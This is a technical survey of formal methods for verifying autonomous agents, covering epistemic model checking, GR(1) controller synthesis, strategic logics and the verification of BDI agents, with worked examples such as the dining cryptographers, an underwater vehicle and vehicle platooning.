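Recent work applies knowledge-based programs to more practical protocols, though people still do much of the derivation. In 2023, Kaya Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden studied consensus, where agents must agree on a value although some may fail to send or receive messages. They separated what the agents tell each other from how they decide. Earlier optimal protocols had each agent send everything it had observed, which is impractical. Their knowledge-based program also works when agents send less, and agents running its implementations decide as early as is possible with the information exchanged, provided that exchange meets a certain condition. Alpturer, Gerald Huang and van der Meyden have also used MCK to synthesise optimal consensus protocols for several kinds of failure and message.

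In 2024 Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden studied road junctions without traffic lights, where vehicles agree on the right of way by radio. A designer first writes a policy as if somebody could see the whole junction. A knowledge-based program then turns it into a protocol for vehicles that each have only partial information. The researchers proved that the resulting protocols prevent collisions and let every vehicle through eventually, and that under further conditions they avoid unnecessary waiting. The proofs concern an abstract junction and do not involve tests on vehicles.

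### Synthesis without knowledge operators

Robotics has made more use of a method that does not mention knowledge at all. In 2006 Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar described an efficient algorithm for a class of temporal specifications called *GR(1)*, short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1". A specification in this class has the form

$$\Big(\theta_e \wedge \Box\rho_e \wedge \bigwedge_{i=1}^{m} \Box\Diamond A_i\Big) \;\to\; \Big(\theta_s \wedge \Box\rho_s \wedge \bigwedge_{j=1}^{n} \Box\Diamond G_j\Big).$$

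The left side contains assumptions about the environment, and the right side contains requirements on the controller. Each side has an initial condition $\theta$, a rule $\rho$ about permitted steps, and conditions marked $\Box\Diamond$, which must hold infinitely often.

For example, a courier robot has to keep visiting an office and a laboratory connected by a corridor. It may enter the laboratory only when a door sensor reads "open". The designer assumes that the sensor will read "open" again and again. A robot that waits in the corridor is then certain to get in, but one that keeps moving between the office and the corridor could miss every opening, because the door might open only while it is in the office.

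The algorithm finds such behaviour by solving a game between the controller and its environment. Let $Pre(X)$ be the states from which the controller can force the next state into $X$, whatever input arrives. For each goal $G_j$, the algorithm looks for the set $Z_j$ of states from which the controller can win while pursuing that goal:

$$Z_j = \mu Y.\ \bigvee_{i=1}^{m} \nu X.\ \big[(G_j \wedge Pre(Z_{j+1})) \vee Pre(Y) \vee (\neg A_i \wedge Pre(X))\big].$$

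Here $\mu$ denotes the smallest solution and $\nu$ the largest, and after the last goal the controller returns to the first. The algorithm takes the largest sets $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ that satisfy all these equations together. In each equation, the first option is that the controller has reached its goal and can go on to the next. The second is that it can get one step closer. The third is that assumption $A_i$ is currently false and the controller can wait until that changes. For example, the courier in the corridor can wait while the sensor reads "closed".

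For GR(1) specifications, the number of operations on sets of states grows with the square of the number of states, whereas synthesis from general temporal specifications can take doubly exponential time. GR(1) synthesis still takes a lot of computation, because each additional true-or-false variable doubles the number of states.

From 2007, Hadas Kress-Gazit, Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas used the method to build robot controllers. They divided the robot's surroundings into regions. The controller's inputs are sensor readings, and its outputs determine which neighbouring region the robot enters and which other actions it takes. A lower-level controller then produces the continuous motion between regions.

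The specification says that if the assumptions hold, so do the guarantees, so when an assumption fails, the specification is true whatever the controller does. A controller can even satisfy it by making an assumption fail. If the courier can hold the laboratory door shut by leaning against it, it can lean there forever. The assumption that "the sensor reads 'open' again and again" is then false, and the courier satisfies the specification without making any deliveries.

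The standard algorithm also assumes that the controller sees every variable in the game, but the halting robot sees only the reading from an inaccurate sensor. If the designer includes the robot's true position as an input, the algorithm may return "halt at position 2", which the robot cannot carry out. If the designer leaves the position out, the requirement "halt inside the region" cannot be written and has to become "halt when the reading is 3 or more". The designer must then work out by hand what the readings guarantee, which is the part of the problem that MCK and Gammie's algorithm solve. The designer can also add the set of positions that the robot considers possible to the game's state, but there may be exponentially many such sets, so the method may lose the advantage of a fast algorithm.

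## How is the knowledge of a finished agent checked?

A hand-designed agent has no derivation showing what its states guarantee, and a synthesised agent loses its guarantee once somebody changes it. Anyone can work out on paper what a machine as small as the six-state robot knows. *Epistemic model checking* does the same calculation by computer for machines with billions of states. The checker takes a description of the agents and a formula about knowledge and time, and determines whether the formula holds from every initial state.

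Joseph Halpern and Moshe Vardi suggested the idea of checking what an agent knows in 1991. *SIGACT News Logic Column 19* (2007) dates the first technical work to the end of the 1990s, when Ron van der Meyden and Shilov analysed how much computation it takes to check agents with perfect recall. UNSW's *MCK 1.1.0 User Manual* (2014) dates the first release of MCK, a checker later extended for synthesis, to 2003. MCMAS, a checker from Imperial College London, also came out in 2003.

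### Removing the states that leave room for doubt

The procedure in Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015), in *MCMAS*, has four steps:

1. Describe the agents. Each agent, including the environment, has a finite set of local states, a list of actions, a protocol that determines which actions it may take in each local state, and a rule that gives its next local state from its present one and everybody's actions.
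2. Compute the reachable global states. Start with the initial states, add every state that one joint step can lead to, and repeat until nothing new appears. Call the result $S$.
3. Label each state in $S$ with the basic facts that hold there.
4. Evaluate the formula from the inside out, and find the set of states where each part holds. "Not $p$" holds in the states of $S$ where $p$ does not, and "$p$ or $q$" holds in the union of two sets.

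For $K(i,p)$, "agent $i$ knows that $p$", the checker computes

$$X = \{s \in S : p \text{ fails at } s\}, \qquad Y = \{s \in S : i \text{ has the same local state at } s \text{ as at some } s' \in X\}.$$

The agent knows $p$ in exactly those states of $S$ that are not in $Y$. This follows from the definition of knowledge, under which an agent does not know $p$ when $p$ is false in some reachable state with the same local state. The result is a set of states, so the checker can use it to evaluate a larger formula, including one about what another agent knows.

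### Passing a bit over an unreliable line

Lomuscio and colleagues demonstrated MCMAS on the ordinary program for sending a single bit, in which the sender repeats the bit until the receiver's acknowledgement arrives. At each step the environment lets messages through in both directions, one direction or neither, but it never alters them.

The sender has four local states, because the bit may be 0 or 1 and the acknowledgement may or may not have arrived. The receiver has three (it holds nothing, 0 or 1) and the environment has four. That makes 48 combinations, of which 18 are reachable. Neither agent can see the environment's state, so for questions about the bit these 18 reduce to six:

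| State | Bit | Acknowledged | Receiver holds | Receiver knows the bit is 0 | Sender knows that the receiver knows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | no | nothing | no | no |
| B | 0 | no | 0 | yes | no |
| C | 0 | yes | 0 | yes | yes |
| D | 1 | no | nothing | no | no |
| E | 1 | no | 1 | no | no |
| F | 1 | yes | 1 | no | no |

The bit is not 0 in D, E and F, where the receiver holds either nothing or 1. Removing every state where it holds nothing or 1 leaves B and C, the states where the receiver knows that the bit is 0.

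Checking the sender's knowledge takes one more round. "The receiver knows that the bit is 0" is false in A, D, E and F, so the sender cannot know it in those states. The sender cannot know it in B either, because it has a 0 and no acknowledgement there, exactly as in A. Only C remains. So whenever the bit is 0 and the acknowledgement has arrived, the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit, and MCMAS confirms this.

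Another round leaves no states. The receiver holds 0 in both B and C, so it never learns that its acknowledgement got through. For common knowledge, MCMAS starts with the states where the fact fails and keeps adding every state that some agent in the group cannot tell apart from a state already in the set. The receiver cannot tell D from A, the sender cannot tell A from B, and the receiver cannot tell B from C. All six states end up in the set, so the bit never becomes common knowledge.

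Whether the receiver knows the bit depends on which states are reachable. The 48 combinations include some in which the bit is 1 and the receiver holds 0. If the line could alter a message, these states would be reachable, and a receiver holding 0 would no longer know the bit.

In the model so far, the receiver may never learn the bit, because the environment may drop every message. The designer can add a *fairness condition*, which limits the check to certain infinite runs, in this example those where the line works in both directions infinitely often. The receiver is then certain to get the bit, since the sender repeats it until an acknowledgement arrives.

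When an agent does not know a fact, MCMAS can produce a counterexample, a state that the agent cannot rule out and where the fact is false. For the receiver in state A, that state is D. A designer can often see from the counterexample which information the agent is missing.

### Large sets of states

Both checkers store sets of states as binary decision diagrams, as the synthesis tool does. A model with $N$ states needs about $\log_2 N$ true-or-false variables. The knowledge step suits this representation well because the checker never has to compare two states directly. To find the states that agent $i$ confuses with those in $X$, MCMAS deletes from the diagram for $X$ every variable that is not part of agent $i$'s local state, then intersects the result with $S$. With D, E and F from the example, deleting the variables of the sender and the environment leaves the condition "the receiver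 holds nothing or 1". Intersecting this with $S$ gives A, D, E and F.

Lomuscio and colleagues tested how much the order of the variables matters by trying four orders on a puzzle about a general who races his horses against a king's. With 40 horses, the check took 224 seconds under one order and had not finished after 24 hours under another. The number of states alone is also a poor guide to how long a check will take. The order that took 224 seconds for 40 horses took 2,450 seconds for 35, a difference they attributed to the more regular structure of the larger model.

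On the muddy children puzzle, MCMAS handled 120 children in 13 minutes with the best order. Its task was much easier than the synthesis tool's, because it was given the children's program and only had to check that a muddy child's claim to know is correct.

### What memory costs

MCMAS uses observational semantics, so an agent knows only what follows from its current local state. A designer who wants the agent to remember a few earlier observations has to add variables that store them. MCK also offers clock semantics and perfect recall. In 2013, Huang and van der Meyden listed it as the only one of four checkers that offered these.

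*MCK* (Gammie and van der Meyden, 2004) showed that a program can pass a check under one semantics and fail it under another. Its example is the robot that has to halt at position 2, 3 or 4 and whose sensor may be wrong by 1. In this version the robot moves exactly one position per tick until it halts, which it does on a reading of 3 or more. MCK checked whether the reading is at least 3 exactly when the robot knows that it is in the region. This is true under observational semantics but fails after two ticks under perfect recall, because a robot that remembers two observations knows that it has moved twice and must be at position 2, even if the sensor reads 1. The program is safe, but it doesn't use everything that a robot with memory would know.

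If the robot may also stay in place at a tick, the condition holds after two ticks but fails after three, because a robot that has halted after reading 3 and then reads 2 still remembers the 3.

For observational and clock semantics, MCK needs only sets of states. For perfect recall, it must map every possible sequence of observations to the set of states that the sequence allows. Eight possible readings give about a billion sequences of length ten, though many may be impossible and a decision diagram can merge those with the same result. The 2004 version therefore accepted perfect recall only in formulas about what holds a fixed number of steps ahead, but it allowed any mixture of knowledge and time with observational semantics.

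We can avoid listing sequences by tracking the set of states that the agent considers possible. An environment with ten states has at most 1,023 such sets. But to check what Alice knows about what Bob knows, we also have to track which sets Alice thinks Bob may have. There are up to 5,120 pairs of a state and a set for Bob that contains it, and so up to $2^{5120}$ sets of such pairs. Each further level of "knows that the other knows" adds another exponential in the worst case.

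*Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, by Huang and van der Meyden, gives algorithms based on decision diagrams for parts of a richer temporal logic, and also covers asynchronous perfect recall.

### Proving that somebody does not know

Security requirements often concern what agents must not know. The standard example is David Chaum's *dining cryptographers*. Several cryptographers have dinner at a round table, and either one of them or their employer has paid. They want to find out whether one of them paid, without revealing who.

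Each cryptographer tosses a coin and shows it only to the neighbour on the right. Everyone then sees two coins and announces whether they are the same or different, except that a cryptographer who paid announces the opposite of what they see. Around the table, the coins change from heads to tails as often as they change back, so the true number of differences is even. One false announcement makes the announced number odd, so an odd number of "different" announcements means that a cryptographer paid, and an even number means that the employer did.

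Suppose there are three cryptographers and the second one paid. The first cannot see the coin that the second and third share. If that coin had landed the other way and the third had paid, the second and third would have made the same announcements. The first therefore cannot tell which of them paid, only that one of them did.

Lomuscio and colleagues wrote the requirement for cryptographer 1 as follows, where $paid_i$ means that cryptographer $i$ paid and AG means "always, on every run":

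$$AG\Big((\textit{all have announced} \wedge \neg paid_1) \to \big(K(1, \textit{none of us paid}) \vee (K(1, \textit{one of the others paid}) \wedge \bigwedge_{i \geq 2} \neg K(1, paid_i))\big)\Big)$$

The checker must also verify that cryptographer 1 does not know at the end that cryptographer $i$ paid. For every state where the announcements are complete and cryptographer 1 knows that one of the others paid, it must find a reachable state in which cryptographer 1 has the same local state but cryptographer $i$ did not pay. The set $Y$ contains all the states for which such a reachable state exists.

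Modelling errors therefore have opposite effects on the two kinds of claim. If a designer includes states that could never occur, the agents in the model may know less than the real ones. A proof that a robot knows the door is open still holds, but a proof that an eavesdropper doesn't know a secret may not, because the only state that leaves the eavesdropper in doubt may be an impossible one. Leaving out memory can also make the modelled agents know less. Under observational semantics, a proof of ignorance holds for a curious cryptographer only if the modelled local state includes everything they could have written down.

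Ignorance is also a weak form of secrecy. If the hidden coin lands heads 99 times out of 100, the first cryptographer still does not know who paid but can make a very good guess. *Symbolic Model Checking of Probabilistic Knowledge* (Huang, Luo and van der Meyden, 2011) extended MCK to handle an agent's probabilities under perfect recall, and tested the extension on this protocol.

The requirement above also served as a speed test for MCMAS, MCK and MCTK, a third checker that builds on an established tool for temporal logic. All three used observational semantics. The times are in seconds:

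| Cryptographers | MCMAS | MCK | MCTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.4 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 75 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 47,937 | 35 |
| 30 | 1.5 | over 24 hours | 2.9 |
| 50 | 13 | over 24 hours | 72 |
| 60 | 14 | over 24 hours | over 24 hours |

MCMAS checked the protocol for sixty cryptographers in 14 seconds, although there are about $7 \times 10^{19}$ ways for the coins to land and the bill to be paid. MCMAS's developers ran the comparison with MCK themselves, on this one protocol, and suggested that MCMAS's advantage may come from constructing the set of reachable states in a better way. The comparison did not test the kinds of memory that MCK offers and MCMAS lacks.

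In 2009 Lomuscio, Boureanu and Cohen used MCMAS to check a public collection of authentication protocols, in which two parties establish each other's identity. A compiler translated each protocol into agents and its goals into formulas about knowledge. MCMAS confirmed known errors in some of the protocols, and its counterexamples showed how an attack would work.

### Faults in an underwater vehicle

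Autosub6000 is an autonomous submarine that surveys the sea floor at depths of several thousand metres. It has travelled 30 km under an Antarctic ice shelf, where its ship could neither contact nor rescue it. Its subsystems therefore have to recognise faults themselves. *Verifying fault tolerance and self-diagnosability of an autonomous underwater vehicle* (Ezekiel, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2011) used MCMAS to check whether they would.

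The team modelled the vehicle in Simulink and Stateflow, software commonly used to design control systems, and consulted the engineers who had built the vehicle. The model file had 15,000 lines. A compiler turned the discrete part of the model into 27 agents, including mission control, the echosounder, the obstacle-avoidance processes, the battery monitor, the sea and a human watching from the ship.

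A second compiler then injected the faults. For each fault, it added an agent that only triggers that fault, and altered the agent that the fault affects. Whenever the new agent performs the action "inject", the altered agent misbehaves, and otherwise it works as before. The user chooses the timing, for example constantly, at random, or from a random moment onwards. Some initial states rule the fault out for the whole run, so one model contains both healthy and faulty runs. Checking knowledge requires both, because an agent knows that a fault has occurred only if its local state never arises without that fault.

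With the engineers' help, the team chose 13 faults and wrote 85 specifications. About $4.7 \times 10^{10}$ states were reachable, out of $6.2 \times 10^{27}$ combinations, and MCMAS checked all the specifications in just under two hours with about 203 MB of memory. Ezekiel and colleagues described five of them in detail, all of which turned out to be true:

- If the battery has run low and the vehicle does not look faulty from outside, mission control eventually enters a state that ends the mission.
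- Whenever mission control is in that state, it knows that the battery is low or that one of four obstacle-avoidance failures has occurred, but it does not know which of the five it is.
- Once the echosounder knows that there is an object ahead, the process that steers round obstacles eventually knows that there is something to avoid.
- Once the steering process knows this, so does the timer that limits how long an avoidance manoeuvre may last.
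- The same knowledge also reaches every member of a group of four avoidance agents, including the timer.

Ezekiel and colleagues took the result about mission control as evidence that it can diagnose these failures. But mission control knows only that something in the list has gone wrong, which is enough to end a mission but not to make a repair. The result also includes mission control not knowing which fault it is, which is true of the present design but would be false of a better one. The formulas about obstacles use "eventually", which sets no deadline, so they would also be true of a vehicle whose steering process learned of the iceberg after the collision.

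Verification uncovered bugs, but they came from oversights in building the model, and the team corrected them. The team reported no fault in the submarine itself. All the results concern a discrete version of its software with the chosen faults. If an unlisted fault also ended the mission, mission control would not know that one of the five had occurred.

In *A methodology for automatic diagnosability analysis*, Ezekiel and Lomuscio (2010) had already automated the search for which agents can diagnose which faults, but the team had not yet tried this on Autosub6000.

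### Can the agents bring knowledge about?

All these checks take the agents' behaviour as given. A designer may also want to know whether some behaviour would lead to a certain state of knowledge. For this, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2002), in *Tractable Multiagent Planning for Epistemic Goals*, added knowledge to *alternating-time temporal logic*, or ATL. In ATL, $\langle\langle A \rangle\rangle \Diamond p$ means that the agents in group $A$ have a joint strategy that eventually makes $p$ true, whatever the others do. For example, Alice can share a secret $p$ with Bob and keep it from Eve if

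$$\langle\langle \text{Alice}, \text{Bob} \rangle\rangle \Diamond \big(K(\text{Alice},p) \wedge K(\text{Bob},p) \wedge \neg K(\text{Eve},p)\big).$$

The checker finds the states where this holds by working backwards. It starts with the set of states where the goal is true, adds every state from which the group can force the next state into the set, and repeats until the set stops growing. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge showed that this takes polynomial time in the size of the model and the formula.

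But their definition lets a strategy depend on facts the agents cannot see. Suppose the combination of Moore's safe is 1, 2 or 3, and Bob, who does not know which, gets one attempt. In each of the three states, some number opens the safe, so the backward search finds that Bob has a strategy, which is to dial 1 if the combination is 1, 2 if it is 2, and 3 if it is 3. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge illustrated their logic with a formula by which Bob can open a safe if he knows the combination, but by their definition of a strategy he could open it without knowing it.

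To rule out such guessing, a strategy has to be *uniform*, meaning that the agent takes the same action in all states where it has the same local state. Bob then has three strategies, and each fails for two of the combinations. One must also judge a strategy by all the states that the agent considers possible, because "always dial 2" is uniform and succeeds by luck from the state where the combination is 2. MCMAS has an option for uniform strategies that requires a single strategy to work from every initial state.

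Uniformity makes checking harder. The backward search chooses an action for each state separately, but a uniform strategy must choose the same action in all states that look the same to the agent. The checker therefore has to consider whole strategies, and an agent with 20 local states and two actions in each has $2^{20}$ strategies, or about a million.

Checking a known solution is easier than finding one. In one puzzle, a warden takes prisoners one at a time to a room where they can switch a light on or off. They all go free if one of them correctly announces that everybody has been in the room, but they all die if the announcement is wrong. The light is their only means of communication. Lomuscio and colleagues programmed the prisoners with a solution and used MCMAS to confirm that it leads to their release. The puzzle has 100 prisoners, but the largest reported check had 25 and took about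 two hours.

### Strategies with memory

If Bob may try the safe as often as he likes, he can open it by remembering his attempts and working through all three numbers. But if his local state stays the same after a failed attempt, a uniform strategy makes him dial the same number forever.

With perfect recall, however, no algorithm can decide in general whether a group has a suitable strategy. Researchers had repeated this claim for years, based on unpublished work by Yannakakis, before Dima and Ţiplea (2011) proved it in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. Their proof turns any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a game with three agents, in which agents 1 and 2 can avoid an error state forever exactly when the machine never halts.

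As in the proof about lost messages, many histories of the same length form a line. Some stand for cells of the machine's tape, and another history acts as a separator between each pair of neighbouring cells. Agent 1 cannot tell a cell from the separator on its right, and agent 2 cannot tell that separator from the next cell. Agent 3 decides which history occurs, so agents 1 and 2 need a strategy that works for every history.

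Suppose the machine's head is at cell 2 and has to move to cell 3:

1. At cell 2, agent 1 can avoid the error only with an action that names this move.
2. Agent 1 cannot tell cell 2 from the separator, so it names the move there too. This changes the separator's state.
3. At the separator, agent 2 can now avoid the error only by naming the same move.
4. Agent 2 cannot tell the separator from cell 3, so it names the move there too, and this places the head at cell 3.

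The agents must act alike in histories they cannot distinguish. This requirement thus carries information along the tape, and the agents have to simulate the machine correctly to stay out of the error state. An algorithm that could decide whether they have a strategy could also decide whether the machine halts. The strategies are easy to compute, so Dima and Ţiplea attributed the undecidability mainly to the agents' limited view of the state. If the agents have no memory, the problem is decidable because there are only finitely many strategies to try.

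Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, showed that the problem becomes decidable again for some classes of system, such as those whose agents can be ranked by how much they observe. Their result covers formulas about ability alone. When the formulas are also about knowledge, such a ranking is not always enough for decidability, as van der Meyden and Wilke found for synthesis.

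### Checkers in 2025 and 2026

Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden (2025), in *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols*, used MCK to check whether agents in published protocols decide as early as they could. In one version of the problem, all non-faulty agents must decide on the same value at the same time. They can do so as soon as they have common knowledge that some agent started with that value. But an agent may be faulty without knowing it, so the condition replaces knowledge of a fact $p$ with a weaker notion, in which agent $i$ need only know that *if* it is not faulty, then $p$ is true.

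MCK checked whether the protocol lets the agents decide as soon as they meet this condition. Some of the published protocols made agents wait longer than necessary, given the messages they exchange. Alpturer and colleagues concluded that such checks are feasible for small models, but they did not prove that the improved protocols are optimal for every number of agents.

Tools for checking strategic ability have also improved. *ATL*AS* (2025) checked a model with more than three million states in under an hour and a half. The formula in that test requires a group to drive a counter to its maximum and does not involve knowledge, so the state count is not directly comparable with the submarine's $4.7 \times 10^{10}$. *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled By Epistemic Process Calculus* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) combines ability and knowledge in a notation for communicating processes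 and gives an algorithm that explores the state space.

The polynomial time bound for ATL with knowledge also looks less useful when the model has a compact description. A description with $n$ true-or-false variables may define a model with $2^n$ states, so an algorithm that runs in polynomial time in the number of states can take exponential time in the length of the description. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) studies how hard verification is when formulas define the model's possible steps.

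An ordinary check also covers only a fixed number of agents, so a proof for sixty cryptographers doesn't automatically hold for sixty-one. Imperial College London's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* offers experimental variants of MCMAS that remove this restriction: MCMAS-P for systems with any number of agents, MCMAS-S for security properties of such systems, and MCMAS-OP for open systems.

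## What can be proved about an agent whose beliefs may be false?

An agent can only know what is true, but many robots act on stored statements that may be false. One widely used design is the *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agent. Its *beliefs* are statements in a database about itself and its surroundings. Its *desires*, or goals, describe what it should bring about. Its *intentions* are the goals it is pursuing and the plans it has chosen for them. While the agent runs, an interpreter uses all three to pick the next action.

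### Two designs from the same laboratory

*Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes an early system of this kind, the *procedural reasoning system* (PRS). Georgeff and Lansky built it at SRI International while Kaelbling was developing Rex there. PRS has a database of beliefs, a set of current goals and a library of procedures. Each procedure has a condition for using it and a network of subgoals. The interpreter finds the procedures whose conditions fit the current beliefs and goals, chooses one and adds it to a stack of active procedures, which are the system's intentions.

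PRS controlled the robot Flakey, which played an astronaut's assistant on a space station. When asked to fetch a wrench, the robot first makes a rough plan, such as "go to the end of the corridor, turn right, take the third room on the left", and works out each leg only when it gets there. If it detects a warning light for one of the station's jets, it interrupts the errand, diagnoses the fault and then goes back to fetching the wrench. Flakey did much of this in real hallways, although a person at a keyboard simulated the malfunction.

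A Rex program becomes a fixed circuit before the robot runs, whereas PRS keeps its procedures in a form that lets the interpreter choose between them, postpone them or abandon them. Georgeff and Lansky called Kaelbling's architecture interesting, but they thought that most work on reactive robots dealt only with navigation and low-level actions. Nobody had yet extended it to a robot that could change its priorities completely.

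PRS has no theorem connecting its database to the world. The last step of Flakey's procedure for leaving a room writes the robot's new position into the database. If the robot has got stuck in the doorway, that entry is false, but later procedures will still rely on it. Rosenschein's construction would require the designer to show beforehand that a register can hold such a value only when the proposition that value represents is true.

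Because an agent's beliefs may be false, the usual logic of belief, KD45, drops the axiom that whatever the agent believes is true. It instead requires beliefs to be consistent, and keeps the two introspection axioms. We therefore cannot infer from "the robot believes that the door is open" whether the door is open.

### Checking the program that decides

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) shows how to prove something useful about an agent even though its beliefs may be false. It divides the machine into layers. A conventional control system works with continuous quantities, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3. An *abstraction engine* turns these into statements such as "the thruster is broken". A BDI agent makes decisions based on these statements, and the proof covers only this agent.

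The requirement that nothing bad ever happens, $\Box\neg\textit{bad}$, therefore becomes $\Box B\neg\textit{bad}$, where $B$ means that the agent believes what follows. Dennis and colleagues paraphrase this as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which is weaker than the formula. An agent with an empty database satisfies the paraphrase but not the formula, because it believes neither that something bad is happening nor that nothing bad is. A designer who wants the stronger version needs a separate belief such as "safe", because Dennis and colleagues' checker accepts only simple statements after $B$.

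The checker, AJPF, performs *program model checking*, which explores every possible execution of the actual program instead of a model of it. The agent's program is written in Gwendolen, a language for BDI agents whose interpreter runs in Java. AJPF runs this interpreter on a Java virtual machine that can return to any earlier choice and try the alternatives. AJPF determines whether the agent believes $p$ by checking whether the interpreter can derive $p$ from the current database. Unlike a checker for knowledge, it does not have to look for other states that the agent cannot distinguish from the current one.

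Dennis and colleagues model the environment only by its effect on the database. They read the abstraction engine's code to find every belief it can send, and AJPF then tries all combinations of these beliefs, including physically absurd ones.

### An obstacle ahead

Suppose a robot has a permanent goal to patrol and three plans, in a simplified form of Gwendolen. Each line gives the goal, the condition for using the plan, and the action:

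```
patrol : not believe obstacle                       <- drive_forward
patrol : believe obstacle, believe clear_right      <- turn_right
patrol : believe obstacle, not believe clear_right  <- stop
```

The requirement is that if the robot believes an obstacle is ahead, it eventually stops or turns:

$$\Box\big(B\,\textit{obstacle} \to \Diamond(A\,\textit{stop} \vee A\,\textit{turn})\big)$$

Here $A$ means that the agent's latest action was the one named. The check goes as follows:

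1. The robot can receive two beliefs, "obstacle" and "clear on the right", and each may be present or absent. When the program asks for its perceptions, AJPF splits the execution into four branches.
2. In each branch the interpreter runs the program. Without the belief in an obstacle the robot drives forward. With both beliefs it turns, and with only the belief in an obstacle it stops.
3. After the action, the execution splits into four again. AJPF abandons a branch when it reaches a state it has already examined.
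4. Throughout, AJPF looks for a run in which the robot believes in an obstacle and from then on neither stops nor turns. There is none, so the requirement holds.

Suppose the programmer writes the last condition as "believe blocked on the right", expecting the sensor always to report either "clear" or "blocked". AJPF also tries the case where the sensor reports neither. No plan then applies, so the robot takes no further action, and AJPF returns this run as a counterexample. Tests with a working sensor might never have produced this run.

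Dennis and colleagues simplify by assuming that reasoning takes no time, so AJPF changes the perceptions only when the agent acts. This affects the result, because otherwise the belief in an obstacle could appear and disappear before the interpreter had chosen a plan, and the robot might drive forward for ever.

The requirement also holds for a robot whose camera is covered in mud, since that robot never believes there is an obstacle. To prove anything about real obstacles, we need an assumption about the sensor:

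$$\Box(\textit{obstacle} \to \Diamond B\,\textit{obstacle})$$

If there is an obstacle, the robot eventually believes there is one, and once it believes this, it eventually stops or turns. These two steps complete the proof, but neither has a deadline, so the robot might stop only after hitting the obstacle.

This argument still holds if the agent raises false alarms, but not if it misses obstacles. Other requirements need the opposite assumption, that what the agent believes is true. Dennis and colleagues also wrote an agent for adaptive cruise control and proved that whenever it accelerates, it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front. To conclude that the distance really is safe, we must assume $\Box(B\,\textit{safe} \to \textit{safe})$. This is the truth axiom of S5 for a single belief, and here it has to be justified.

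For cruise control, Loos and colleagues had already supplied part of the justification by using the theorem prover KeYmaera to show that cars keeping a certain distance never collide. Dennis and colleagues added goals and rules of the Highway Code, such as returning to the left lane after overtaking, and checked that the agent still respected the condition for accelerating. They assumed that another component calculated the safe distance correctly. If that component left out the distance a car covers before its brakes respond, the agent would still pass the check.

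In Dennis and colleagues' simplest example, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a buried person. They used AJPF to prove that if the robot never believes that it sees the person, it eventually believes that it has visited every square. They then assumed that the robot's sensor and motors work correctly and that the person stays still. With these assumptions, a theorem prover derived that the robot finds the person. The proof fails if the person may move, because the robot and the person could keep missing each other.

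### What it costs to check the real program

Dennis and colleagues also applied AJPF to satellites that fly in formation and switch to a spare fuel line if a thruster fails. These are some of their results on a laptop. The requirements differ from row to row:

| Agent and situation | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no faults | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One satellite, one thruster may fail | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
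| One satellite, three thrusters may fail | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| Leader of four satellites forming a line | 1,381 | 18 minutes |
| The same leader, changing from a square to a line | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |

The checker for Autosub6000 covered about $4.7 \times 10^{10}$ states in just under two hours. Its count is not strictly comparable with AJPF's, but the gap is huge. The Autosub6000 checker handled large sets of states at once in a compact model, while AJPF has to run the program to produce each new state.

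The team had already tested the satellite program in simulation and on hardware, partly with a "gremlin" agent that caused faults. AJPF found errors that these tests had missed, in cases such as a thruster breaking again after a successful repair, or a report of a broken thruster arriving after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre. The programmers added plans to handle these cases.

### Vehicles in a platoon

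In a platoon, vehicles follow each other closely and automatically behind a leader with a human driver. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) verified the program that decides when a vehicle joins or leaves. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends a request to the leader, which has another vehicle open a gap of about 17 metres. Once the leader agrees, the joining vehicle's driver changes lane by hand. Automatic speed control then brings the vehicle closer to the one in front, and automatic steering takes over when the distance between them is less than 20 metres.

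AJPF checked the program of a single follower. The requirements included these:

- If the vehicle never believes that the leader has agreed, it never starts to change lane and never switches on automatic speed control.
- If it never believes that it has changed lane, it never switches on automatic speed control.
- If it never believes that it is close enough to the vehicle in front, it never switches on automatic steering.
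- If it never believes that the leader has let it leave, it never switches off automatic control.
- If it asks to join, is not yet in the right lane and eventually receives the leader's agreement, it eventually starts to change lane.

The check took around 12 hours. Kamali and colleagues gave no state counts.

The rules with "never" are stronger than they look, because AJPF tries every sequence of inputs. In a single run, a vehicle could switch on its steering at 100 metres and still satisfy the rule about steering, provided it later came close enough and believed that it had. But the program's choice can depend only on the inputs so far. If it could switch on the steering too early, it would also do so in a run with the same inputs up to that moment in which the belief never arrives. The rule would fail in that run as long as the vehicle kept trying to join, so the rule also excludes premature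 steering.

AJPF cannot handle clocks, and a whole platoon would be far too large for it. Kamali and colleagues therefore checked timing separately in Uppaal, using a hand-built model made of *timed automata*, which are finite machines with clocks. These automata exchange the same messages as the real programs but have no beliefs. For a leader and three followers, Uppaal confirmed in less than 3 seconds that a vehicle receives the leader's agreement only after the gap has opened, that joining takes 50 to 90 seconds, and that leaving takes 30 to 50 seconds.

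The inputs to that model were engineers' estimates of 15 to 25 seconds to change lane, and 5 to 15 seconds each to adjust a gap or to close up. The steps the paper lists for joining add up to only 30 to 70 seconds, so the automata presumably contain delays that the paper does not list.

Kamali and colleagues proved that the two sets of results can be combined for the whole system. For the checks on beliefs, they removed the deadlines from the environment, so "the message arrives within three seconds" became "the message arrives eventually". This adds runs but keeps every real run, so a requirement that holds in all of them also holds in the real system. For the checks on timing, they assumed that the agents decide instantly, so leaving out their reasoning does not affect the timing. They also checked formulas describing the automata's behaviour against the real program, to show that the two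 matched.

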